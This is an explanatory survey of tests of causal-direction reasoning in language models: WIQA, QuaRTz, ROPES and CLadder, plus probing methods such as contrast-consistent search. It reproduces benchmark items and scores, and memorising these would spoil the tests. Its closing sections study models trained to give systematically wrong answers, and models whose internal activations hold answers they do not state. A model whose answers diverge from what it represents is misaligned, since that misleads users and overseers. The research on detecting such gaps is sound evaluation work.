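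Chains make it harder to answer by matching words. Many people have written that cloudy days have less sunshine, but far fewer have written that they leave less sugar in a leaf. A system also can't tell from the words at the two ends of a chain how many negative links lie between them.

### WIQA

*WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) is a large test of such chains from the Allen Institute, which also built Aristo and QuaRTz. It started with 379 short paragraphs about processes such as beach erosion. For each paragraph, online workers filled in a template, naming a change, its intermediate effect and how these speed up or slow down the outcome. This produced 2,107 "influence graphs", diagrams of changes joined by positive and negative links. A program turned paths of one to three links into questions and multiplied the links' signs to get the answers.

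| Kind of question | Example of the change | Effect on "more erosion by the ocean" | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-paragraph (the text mentions the thing that changes) | The waves are bigger | More | 9,893 |
| Out-of-paragraph (the reader needs outside knowledge) | There is a storm | More | 17,108 |
| No effect | There are more wildfires | No effect | 13,694 |

The answer applies to the whole outcome phrase, including its direction word. One question is how more activity of the heart affects "less waste being removed from the body". The correct answer is "less", meaning that a drop in waste removal becomes less likely. A system that correctly works out that more waste is removed, and therefore answers "more", gets this question wrong.

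The best model in 2019, a version of BERT trained on WIQA, scored 73.8%. People scored 96.3% on a sample of 100 questions. The table also includes a simple rule under which more of anything leads to more of anything else.

| | In-paragraph | Out-of-paragraph | No effect | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More leads to more" rule | 76.3% | 53.6% | 0.3% | 39.4% |
| BERT without the paragraph | 60.3% | 43.7% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
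| BERT with the paragraph | 79.7% | 56.1% | 89.4% | 73.8% |

Nearly all of BERT's advantage over the rule comes from the no-effect questions. On the questions with a real effect, BERT answered about 65% correctly and the rule about 62%. The comparison is a little unfair to BERT, which sometimes lost points by answering "no effect", an answer the rule almost never gave. Still, the comparison weakens the conclusion of Tandon and colleagues that BERT must have some knowledge of causes and effects because it did well without the paragraph. Without the paragraph, BERT did worse than the rule on both kinds of question with a real effect.

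The no-effect questions are also easier than they should be. The researchers made them with changes taken from other paragraphs, so one question about the ocean mentions wildfires. A model can often reject such a pair because the two halves are about different topics, without using any knowledge of influences. That would explain how BERT got 84.2% of them right without the paragraph. A harder control would use two things that belong together but don't affect each other, such as the number of seagulls on a beach and the size of the waves.

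Accuracy fell as chains got longer in *Relational Gating for "What If" Reasoning* (Zheng and Kordjamshidi, 2021), which compared several models, including the paper's own, which picks out the key words in a question and paragraph and looks for relations between them.

| Links in the chain | BERT without the paragraph | BERT | RoBERTa | Zheng and Kordjamshidi's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.1% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 80.5% |
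| Two | 47.3% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| Three | 42.8% | 59.5% | 61.1% | 70.0% |

If BERT had worked through each chain link by link, we might expect its accuracy to fall even more steeply. With a 71.6% chance of getting each sign right, it would get both signs in a two-link chain right 51% of the time and both wrong 8% of the time. Two wrong signs cancel, so it would give the right answer 59% of the time. For three links, the figure would be 54%. BERT did better than this in both cases, which suggests that it often predicted the effect directly from the two ends of the chain. This argument is rough because some links are easier than others, but Tandon and colleagues also found that BERT's answers about whole chains often disagreed with its answers about the separate links.

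*Relevant CommonSense Subgraphs for "What if..." Procedural Reasoning* (Zheng and Kordjamshidi, 2022) reports what seems to be the highest published score on the full test, 82.95%. This score is for a second, smaller test set, on which people score 96.3%. The system looks up relevant facts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The lookup helped most with out-of-paragraph questions, where the system scored 71.1% and BERT scored 58.5%. Many of the facts only record that two things are related, such as nutrients and soil, so they can help a model find a connection but not its sign.

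No leading model of 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on the full test, so these results are best read as a record of older systems. Newer "what if" tests can take a different form. For example, *The Illusion of What If* (2026) collects open-ended questions from sites such as Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and grades the explanations against a list of criteria.

### Training a model to be consistent

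The rules for flips and chains can also be used to train a model. *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) uses them to train RoBERTa in two ways.

First, they added about 25,000 automatically generated questions to WIQA's 30,000 training questions. Some were flipped versions of existing questions, made by replacing words such as "smaller" with their opposites and reversing the answer. Others joined two questions into a chain. For example, if a tsunami makes wood more moist, and moister wood means more weathering, then a tsunami means more weathering. They only built a chain when the first link was positive, so the new question always had the same answer as the second link, and none of these chains required the model to account for a negative first link.

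Second, they penalised inconsistent answers during training. For a flipped pair, the penalty was

|log p(correct answer to the original) − log p(correct answer to the flipped question)|

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. A model that gives the correct answers probabilities of 90% and 45% gets a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. A model that gives both 45% gets no penalty, so this term rewards equal confidence and leaves accuracy to the ordinary part of the training. For a chain, the penalty compares the probability of the conclusion with the product of the probabilities for the two links. This is a debatable target, since someone can be surer that smoking causes cancer than of any particular step in between.

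| Training | Accuracy on WIQA test | Answers that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 12.0% |
| With added questions | 78.3% | 6.0% |
| With added questions and penalty | 78.5% | 5.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the added questions. Adding paraphrases instead of flips and chains hardly changed either figure on the development questions, so the benefit didn't come from extra data alone. The method helped much more when training data was scarce. With a fifth of the original questions, it raised development accuracy from 61.1% to 73.9%. On QuaRel, the earlier set of two-option stories, it raised test accuracy from 80.0% to 85.0%. When Zheng and Kordjamshidi added a similar method to their stronger WIQA model, they gained only 0.1 to 0.15 points.

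On WIQA, rule-breaking fell by half but accuracy rose by only one point. This is possible because a model can be consistent while getting the direction of an effect backwards or answering that clouds have no effect on sunlight. Consistency checks can reveal errors when nobody knows the right answers, but they can't show that a model's answers are correct.

### Causal-Audit

A more recent approach makes a language model build the chain explicitly. In July 2026, Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, tested it on questions that ask for "more" or "less" without a passage. Their system works in four steps:

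1. It extracts the cause and the outcome from the question, and sets aside the outcome's direction word.
2. It has a language model propose effects of the cause, then effects of those effects, each with a sign. It keeps the most promising ones until it reaches the outcome or a limit.
3. It has the model check each link by considering what would happen if someone changed the first quantity. It discards chains with weak links.
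4. It multiplies the signs along each remaining chain and weighs the positive chains against the negative ones. If the evidence is weak or mixed, the language model makes the final choice after seeing the chains.

The researchers used 212 WIQA questions and three small language models.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Causal-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 50.0% | 67.9% |
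| Mistral-7B | 31.1% | 37.7% | 65.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 44.3% | 54.7% | 60.4% |

These gains probably overstate the value of the chains. The scores are the best of several attempts, and 67.9% is also the highest result from 12 settings the researchers tried on the same questions; the lowest was 62.3%. Always answering "less" would score 53.3%.

Some of the comparison scores are also suspiciously low. Mistral's 31.1% is well below chance, so something pushed it towards wrong answers. It may have answered about the quantity itself when the WIQA question was about a phrase like "less waste being removed". Causal-Audit handles the direction word, here "less", in a separate first step, so part of its advantage could come from that step alone. A fairer comparison would give the direct-answer model the same help.

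The written-reasoning scores for Llama and Mistral, along with four scores for other reasoning methods, are identical to those published a year earlier in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025). In that study, the models could still answer "no effect", which was never correct. If Lan and colleagues reused the scores, their own system had an easier task than the models they compared it with.

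Li and colleagues trained models to write out a diagram of causes before answering. With this training, Llama scored 95.3% on CLadder, a test whose questions supply the causal links and probabilities, but only 55.7% on the WIQA questions. The ability to reason from a diagram evidently doesn't help a model much when it has to supply the right links itself.

Both studies left out questions whose correct answer is "no effect". Li and colleagues argued that irrelevant changes do not reflect a model's true causal reasoning. But recognising that there is no chain is part of causal reasoning, and testing this is particularly important for Causal-Audit because it asks a model to find steps leading from the cause towards the outcome. A model given wildfires and beach erosion might well produce such steps. The researchers could check by running the system on WIQA's no-effect questions and counting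 how often any chain remains after the third step.

### Whether the model used the chain

An explicit chain makes errors easier to find, but a right answer doesn't guarantee a right chain. One of Lan and colleagues' own examples is about a patient who has not noticed any new fatigue or muscle aches. The question is whether this makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely. The system correctly answered "less", based on two of its three chains:

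- Having no symptoms lowers the patient's overall health, and better health makes Chagas disease more likely.
- Having no symptoms raises the risk factors for Chagas disease, which raise the probability of infection, which makes Chagas disease less likely.

Each chain contains two wrong signs, which cancel. The system's checks had given the links scores of about 0.9 to 1.0. Causal-Audit used these chains to reach its answer, so its explanation is faithful but wrong.

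A model can also do the opposite and produce a correct chain that played no part in its answer. Rajagopal, Tandon and colleagues (2020), in *What-if I ask you to explain*, trained a model called QUARTET to predict both the answer to a WIQA question and the sentences in the paragraph that link the cause to the outcome. It got 82.1% of the answers right but chose the expected second sentence only 66.0% of the time, so in at least 16% of questions it gave the right answer with a different chain. Some of those chains were reasonable alternatives, and people often disagreed about the second sentence too. But QUARTET predicts the answer and the chain through separate output layers, so even a perfect chain would not show how it reached the answer.

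A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering could use those steps, but it may not judge them consistently. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) had models write out the steps between a cause and an effect, then asked them whether each step was causal. Their judgments were fairly stable when the wording changed from active to passive, but much less consistent when the cause and effect were swapped.

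Flipped pairs offer a simple check on a model's chains. If the model writes one chain for more cloud and another for less cloud, each link should have the same sign in both. If the model changes a sign to suit the second answer, it probably reached that answer some other way and fitted the chain to it.

Better evidence comes from changing a sign and checking whether the answer changes to match. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) did this inside two small language models for sentences with negation. In 77% to 95% of cases, swapping an internal value that represents polarity changed the answer to the one the new value implied. A tester could do something similar with a written chain by reversing one link and asking the model to continue from there. If the answer doesn't change, the model may be relying on what it learned in training instead of the written chain.

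## Direction recalled from training and direction stated in the prompt

When a question comes with information, a model may still answer from what it learned in training. If a prompt contains the sentence "More rain makes pavements damper" and a model correctly answers that less rain makes them drier, it may have used the sentence, or it may have answered the same way without it.

A tester can investigate this by changing the information. Four conditions are useful.

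| Information in the prompt | Example | What success on flipped pairs suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | No sentence | The model recalled the sign and applied it |
| Agrees with common knowledge | More rain makes pavements damper | The model either recalled the sign or read it |
| Contradicts common knowledge | More rain makes pavements drier | The model read the sign and followed it despite what it had learned |
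| Uses invented words | More glorps make trinkles damper | The model read the sign, since it had nothing to recall |

An anti-commonsense item is a question whose stated evidence contradicts what is ordinarily true. These items are especially informative because the answer recalled from training is the opposite of the one supported by the prompt, so a model that answers from memory gets both questions in a flipped pair wrong.

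Following the prompt isn't always sensible, though. A person who reads that rain dries pavements may reasonably assume that the writer made a mistake. A fair test therefore has to make clear that the answer should follow from the stated information. (In economics, a true finding from one setting can also suggest the wrong sign for another.)

### What the QuaRTz sentences added

*QuaRTz* reports results for the first two conditions. The researchers trained BERT on reading exams and then on QuaRTz questions, with or without a background sentence. The last column below is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong, calculated from the item accuracy.

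| Sentence supplied | Item accuracy | Both right minus both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 38 points |
| Found by searching the 400 sentences | 73.7% | 47 points |
| The correct one | 79.8% | 60 points |

The researchers took the 68.8% as a sign of existing knowledge because, without a background sentence, BERT had to get the direction of each effect from somewhere else. It could have learned the directions from the QuaRTz training questions, since two background sentences can be about the same topic. But the score held up when the researchers separated the training and test questions by topic, which makes this less likely. The remaining source is the large body of text BERT was originally trained on.

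This is a reasonable argument, but the researchers don't say whether they separated the topics and balanced the positive and negative influences at the same time. If they ran these checks separately, BERT could have used a different shortcut in each. Neither check would detect whether BERT assumes that good things go together.

However, the 68.8% figure may understate what BERT had learned. Even when given the correct sentence, BERT got a fifth of the questions wrong, compared with 5% for people. It evidently made errors in interpreting the questions or applying the relation, and such errors probably also led to wrong answers about some influences whose signs it had learned.

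The 11-point gain from the correct sentence shows that the information helped, but not how often BERT used it, because the sentence usually supports an answer that BERT could also have recalled. A tester could distinguish answers based on the sentence from recalled ones by reversing the sentence to "More rain causes drier surfaces" and telling the model to treat it as true.

### Applying a passage to a new situation

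In QuaRTz, the information is usually one sentence. ROPES, another question set from the Allen Institute, uses a longer passage from a textbook or Wikipedia. *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019) describes its 14,322 questions. One passage explains that flowers are fertilised more efficiently when animals spread their pollen than when the wind does. A separate story introduces flower type A, which is pollinated by wind, and type B, which is pollinated by animals. The reader has to decide whether B is fertilised more or less efficiently than A.

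Swapping A and B in the question changes the answer from "more" to "less". The researchers encouraged the paid question writers to produce flipped pairs like this one. A system has to read the story to learn which flower is B, because no text outside the test could contain that information. But it could recall the relation between pollinators and fertilisation instead of reading it in the passage.

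Lin and colleagues therefore tested RoBERTa with and without the passages. They scored its answers with F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the expected answer.

| | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|
| Development questions | 70.2 | 55.2 |
| Test questions | 61.1 | 60.4 |

People scored 89.0 on a sample of 400 questions. Giving RoBERTa the passage raised its score on the test questions by less than one point. The model probably made little use of either the passage or its memory, because the researchers considered its score little better than choosing at random between the two sensible answers that most questions have. If it had already known the relations, the passage might also have added little, but its score should have been higher.

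The 15-point difference on the development questions complicates this conclusion. Only two workers wrote the development questions and two others wrote the test questions, so how much the passage helps may depend heavily on the writers' habits. Lin and colleagues had already found that models scored much higher when the same workers wrote both the training and test questions.

Flipped pairs can also help people cheat, because anyone who notices that the two questions have opposite answers needs to work out only one. To prevent this, the researchers never gave a human participant two questions with the same passage or story.

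### CLadder's stated facts and probabilities

The information in QuaRTz and ROPES is meant to be true. CLadder, released in 2023, also includes information that conflicts with common sense. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, describes a version with 10,112 yes-or-no questions. Each question has a short story stating which things affect which, and most stories also give some probabilities. A program calculates the correct answers using the mathematics of causal inference. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls CLadder a closed test because the prompt contains everything needed for the answer.

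The stories state that one thing affects another, but not whether the effect is positive or negative. The model has to infer the sign from the probabilities, which can be difficult when a third factor affects both the cause and the outcome. In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients have small kidney stones and half have large ones, and doctors mostly give a treatment to those with large stones.

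| | Recover with treatment | Recover without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 90% | 80% |
| Large stones | 50% | 40% |
| All patients | 58% | 72% |

The bottom row assumes that 80% of the treated patients have large stones and 80% of the untreated ones have small stones. Treated patients recover less often overall, but only because their cases are harder. The average effect of the treatment is

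Σ P(z) × [P(recovery with treatment, given z) − P(recovery without treatment, given z)]

where z is the size of the stones. This gives 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = +0.1. The treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, although a simple comparison of all patients suggests that it lowers it.

CLadder's questions fall into three levels. The easiest are about which things occur together, the next are about what happens if someone intervenes, and the hardest are about what would have happened if something had been different.

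The question set also has three versions of its stories:

- Commonsense stories mostly come from books and papers on causal inference.
- Anti-commonsense stories replace the cause or outcome with something out of place. In one, the ability to swim affects exam scores, and in another, gender affects peanut allergy.
- Nonsense stories use invented words such as "zory" and "qixy".

The anti-commonsense stories are a weaker test than their name suggests. Most people believe that swimming has no effect on exam scores, not that it has a negative one. A story in which swimming raises scores therefore contradicts the belief that there is no effect, but it doesn't set a remembered sign against a stated one, as a story about rain drying pavements would. (Researchers have also used these items to study models' internal activations.)

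A separate "hard" set comes closer to such a test. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "easy" set gives the effects in each story consistent signs and the hard set reverses them. If the signs in the easy set are the ones people would expect, a model answering from ordinary knowledge should do badly on the hard set.

CLadder varies its direction words through a setting in its question generator, which makes a question about either an increase or a decrease, with equivalents such as "more likely" and "less likely". A tester could use this setting to produce both versions of a question and calculate a pair score, but there appears to be no published pair score for CLadder.

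### Scores on CLadder

Early models did poorly. GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 62.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Jin's CausalCoT prompt, which takes a model through six steps from listing the causal links to doing the arithmetic, raised GPT-4's score to 70.4%. One expert answered 82% of a sample of 50 questions correctly.

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) tested two open models that reason in writing before they answer. The table gives their scores from before they debated their answers with each other.

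| Model | All | Commonsense | Nonsense | Anti-commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.0% | 62.3% | 63.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 with CausalCoT | 70.4% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 78.0% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 84.7% |

After debating, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.5% and Qwen3 scored 89.4%. No model in the table was much worse on anti-commonsense stories, and GPT-4's drop of 1.8 points is small enough to be due to chance. The prompt for the two newer models included a warning that answers might go against common sense, so their results don't show how they would perform without it.

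By 2026, the best models scored well above 90% with reasoning switched on. Clarke and colleagues generated a new set of 9,866 questions, on which GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% with reasoning and 81.4% without, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with reasoning and 84.4% without. On the original questions, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy set, 94.5% on the hard set and 95.2% on the anti-commonsense set. Reversing the signs made no detectable difference, so ordinary knowledge of which way effects go can't explain its success on the hard set.

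### Whether high CLadder scores come from reading the evidence

Clarke and colleagues think the models have instead learned patterns in how CLadder generates its questions. The data have been public since 2023, and a new set from the same program contains the same patterns. A model can answer many questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities in the prompt and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple kind of classifier, scored 87% overall using features such as these probabilities and the presence of certain words.

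This shortcut is a more serious problem for a test of causal inference than for a test of direction. Someone who uses it ignores the possibility that a comparison is misleading, as in the kidney-stone example, but still has to get a sign from the prompt and combine it with a direction word.

Other patterns don't require knowing the sign of an effect. In one group of questions, two things both affect a third but not each other. The answer is always "no" if the question is whether one affects the other, and always "yes" if the question is whether it does *not*. The random forest got all of these right.

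Clarke and colleagues also removed information that the models should have needed. Deleting the background and the list of causal links lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities lowered it further, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the models were using patterns from CLadder.

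Ordinary knowledge is another possible explanation, though, because the new questions used CLadder's commonsense stories. If a story is about smoking and lung disease, a model can guess the sign without any figures. A model that knows ordinary influences should therefore score above chance even after the figures are deleted. Repeating the deletion on the hard set would help to separate the explanations. A model relying on ordinary knowledge should score below 50% there, while one that knows how the hard set reverses its signs could still score above 50%.

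The scores on individual question types also don't fit the simplest version of the researchers' explanation. On one group of questions about what would have happened in a particular case, the random forest scored 49% and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answered only 70% of the questions with the fixed yes-or-no pattern correctly, though it should have found them easy if it had learned that pattern. The large gains from reasoning are easier to explain if the models were calculating than if they were recognising familiar wording.

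But language models can learn subtler patterns than a random forest. Four open models that started between 52% and 64% all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder questions. The leading models also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% on CounterBench. This is evidence that the models' CLadder scores don't carry over to other tests. Oddly, though, every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48% and 53%, with or without reasoning, so something about CounterBench's format may also have lowered their scores.

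### Extracting links among invented words

A simpler test uses invented words and states each influence directly, with no probabilities to compare. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can turn text into the causal diagrams used in system dynamics (SD). The researchers described imaginary systems in sentences such as "The more funkados there are, the more maxabizers there are." The models had to list every causal link, identify its cause and effect, and label it as positive or negative.

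Of the 24 tests, four had a single link, 14 had links forming one loop, and six had several overlapping loops. Any mistake in a diagram counted as a failure. The table gives the share of tests each model passed and the reasons for its failures.

| Model | Passed | Wrong sign only | False link only | Missing link only | Several kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
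| o1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 91.7% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 87.5% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.0% | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.0% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.8% | 6 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 16.7% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
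| GPT-4o mini | 4.2% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 13 |

In nearly half of the failures, only the signs were wrong. GPT-4o found every link correctly, and all 14 of its failures came from one kind of sentence, "the less X, the fewer Y". This describes a positive influence, because both quantities move in the same direction, but GPT-4o labelled it negative. It may have taken any word for a decrease to indicate a negative influence.

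| Sentence | Correct sign | Sign if any decrease word means "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| The more X, the more Y | + | + |
| The more X, the fewer Y | − | − |
| The less X, the more Y | − | − |
| The less X, the fewer Y | + | − |

This shortcut gives the wrong sign only for the last sentence, which matches GPT-4o's errors. People make the same mistake. Schoenberg and colleagues note that students of system dynamics often find it confusing to put a plus sign on a link when both quantities fall. A test with only sentences beginning "the more" would have missed GPT-4o's errors.

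Every wrong sign recorded for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was also a negative label on a positive link. One of its other failures came partly from how it named the variables. From a sentence about fewer frimbulators and fewer whatajigs, it produced a positive link from "Fewer Frimbulators" to "Fewer Whatajigs". The expected answer was a positive link from frimbulators to whatajigs. The two answers describe the same influence, but the scoring program recorded one false link and one missing link.

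## Reading direction from a model's internal activations

When GPT-4o labelled "the less X, the fewer Y" as a negative influence, it may have misread the sentence, or it may have correctly encoded that both quantities fall and then produced the wrong label. Its answers don't show which happened. If a model's weights are public, researchers can look for the correct direction of the effect in its internal activations and compare it with the model's answer.

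### Activations and linear probes

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, often thousands long. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates these numbers, which are called activations. The list for the last token of a prompt matters most here because the model predicts the next token from it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these numbers:

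p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability. Researchers train the probe on examples with known answers, leaving the language model unchanged, and then test it on new examples. High accuracy means that the information can easily be read from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the model may still not use this information, which could be left over from earlier processing.

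Flipped pairs can help identify what a probe detects. Subtracting the activations for a question about less rain from those for the same question about more rain cancels much of what the two share, such as their topic. The difference that remains reflects both the changed direction word and the changed answer. These two can be separated by adding questions in which the cause reduces the effect, since "more" in the question then goes with "less" in the answer.

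| Change in the question | Direction word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Less rain → more rain | Down → up | Dampness: down → up |
| Less friction → more friction | Down → up | Speed: up → down |

A tester could therefore train a probe on positive influences and test it on negative ones. A probe that reads only the direction word would get every negative influence wrong, while one that reads the outcome would get them right.

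A linear probe can't multiply two values together, which is useful here. Suppose the activations contained the direction of the cause, d, and the sign of the influence, s, as separate values of +1 or −1. The probe's score would be a × d + b × s + c. To give the direction of the effect, that score would have to be positive when d and s match and negative when they differ, which is impossible for any choice of a, b and c.

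- For the matching cases, a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives c > 0.
- For the differing cases, a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0. Adding these gives c < 0.

No value of c satisfies both. So if a linear probe predicts the outcome for influences of both signs, including ones it was not trained on, the activations must already combine the two pieces of information. A more complicated probe could do the multiplication itself.

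### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe normally requires the right answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without them. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

1. Write each question twice, followed by "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other.
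2. Record the activations for each copy. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the words themselves.
3. Train a linear probe to give the two copies probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

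Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss the same, so the method can't distinguish a probe that gets everything right from one that gets everything wrong. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate. A test that checks only whether answers reverse on flipped pairs has the same weakness.

On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers scored 83.7%. The researchers also put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to encourage further mistakes. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples evidently changed the model's answers without removing the information that CCS was reading. (Most of the other models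 ignored the misleading examples.)

### Why arbitrary features satisfy the same condition

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the condition perfectly. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with

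p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The first term of the loss is [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answers depend only on the chosen property.

A second theorem applies to any probe and any desired set of answers. If each of the probe's two probabilities, p, is replaced with 1 − p wherever the probe disagrees with the desired answer, a slightly corrected version of the loss does not change.

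In a test of direction, the property a probe detects could be whether the question contains "more". If every question were about whether the outcome increases, a probe that answered "yes" whenever the cause increases would be perfectly consistent. It would also be correct whenever the influence is positive, as it is in most QuaRTz pairs.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, at random. CCS had identified positive reviews well before this change, but its accuracy fell to 50%, and in many runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion rather than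 the tone of the review.

The banana result also limits the argument about multiplication. To be consistent, the probe had to follow the random word while giving opposite answers to the two copies of each prompt. That requires multiplying two values, which a linear probe can't do. In a discussion below a forum post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, participants concluded that the model's activations already contained this product, even though it was useless. The activations might likewise contain the product of a direction word and a sign without the model having worked out an effect. A successful probe would still show that the activations contained both the direction word and the sign.

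*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) shows that the usual baseline of 50% guessing can be too low. Probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy question sets, partly because the method allows a tester to reverse all the answers if fewer than half are right. CCS still did clearly better than random probes. But for most question sets, Roger found at least 20 probes with accuracy similar to the first, each reading a direction in the activations at right angles to all the others, so even a very accurate probe may be only one of many candidates for the model's "belief".

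### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can judge a probe more easily when they know that a model can produce the right answer and have trained it not to. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 96 such models from eight existing ones and 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. For example, Bob's answer to an addition problem was the true sum with its first digit increased by one.

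The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and then applied them to prompts with Bob. If a probe had learned to predict the model's answer, it would have reproduced Bob's mistakes. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answers.

To measure this, the researchers used the AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. They then calculated

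gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and the ceiling is that of one trained on correct answers with Alice. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It used correct answers for training and compared the activations for a true and a false completion. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest ones, it recovered 75%.

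In the addition problems, the model needed the true sum to produce Bob's version, so it is unsurprising that its activations still contained the correct answer. The questions about whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere are more informative, because Bob's answer depended on whether the city was east of Greenwich, which can be determined without the correct answer. The best method still recovered 92% of the gap on the hard questions in this set.

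Training favored keeping the correct answer available in these models, since the same model had to give it to Alice. It would not favor this in a model that had only ever learned the wrong sign of an influence. The choice of layer also mattered, because probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's answer instead of the correct one. In one model, Mistral 7B, the average share of the gap that probes recovered fell from 63% to 41% when the wording was more varied. The share recovered by CCS fell from 67% to zero.

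### Causal Tongue-Tie

In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (May 2026), Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe on CLadder's commonsense questions about causes and then applied it, without further training, to 80 anti-commonsense ones. They compared the probe's accuracy with that of the models' ordinary Yes/No answers. They mention eight models in the text but list nine in the full results.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Yes/No accuracy | Share of answers that were Yes |
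|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.8% | 46.3% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4% | 52.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.4% | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 100% |

(The last column comes from a separate check, in which Yes/No accuracy differed by up to 2.5 points.)

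Ding and Zhang conclude that the models contain the answer supported by the evidence but revert to common sense when they reply. The last column suggests a simpler explanation for some replies. Two models answered Yes to every question, so their accuracy was 47.5%, the share of questions for which Yes was correct.

A larger problem is that the question pairs used with the probe test which of two things causes the other, not whether the effect is an increase or a decrease. Ding and Zhang first describe the pairs as "cause"/"prevent" swaps, but the two questions in their method are whether *c* causes *e* and whether *e* causes *c*. Someone could answer all of these questions correctly without knowing whether smoking raises or lowers the risk of cancer.

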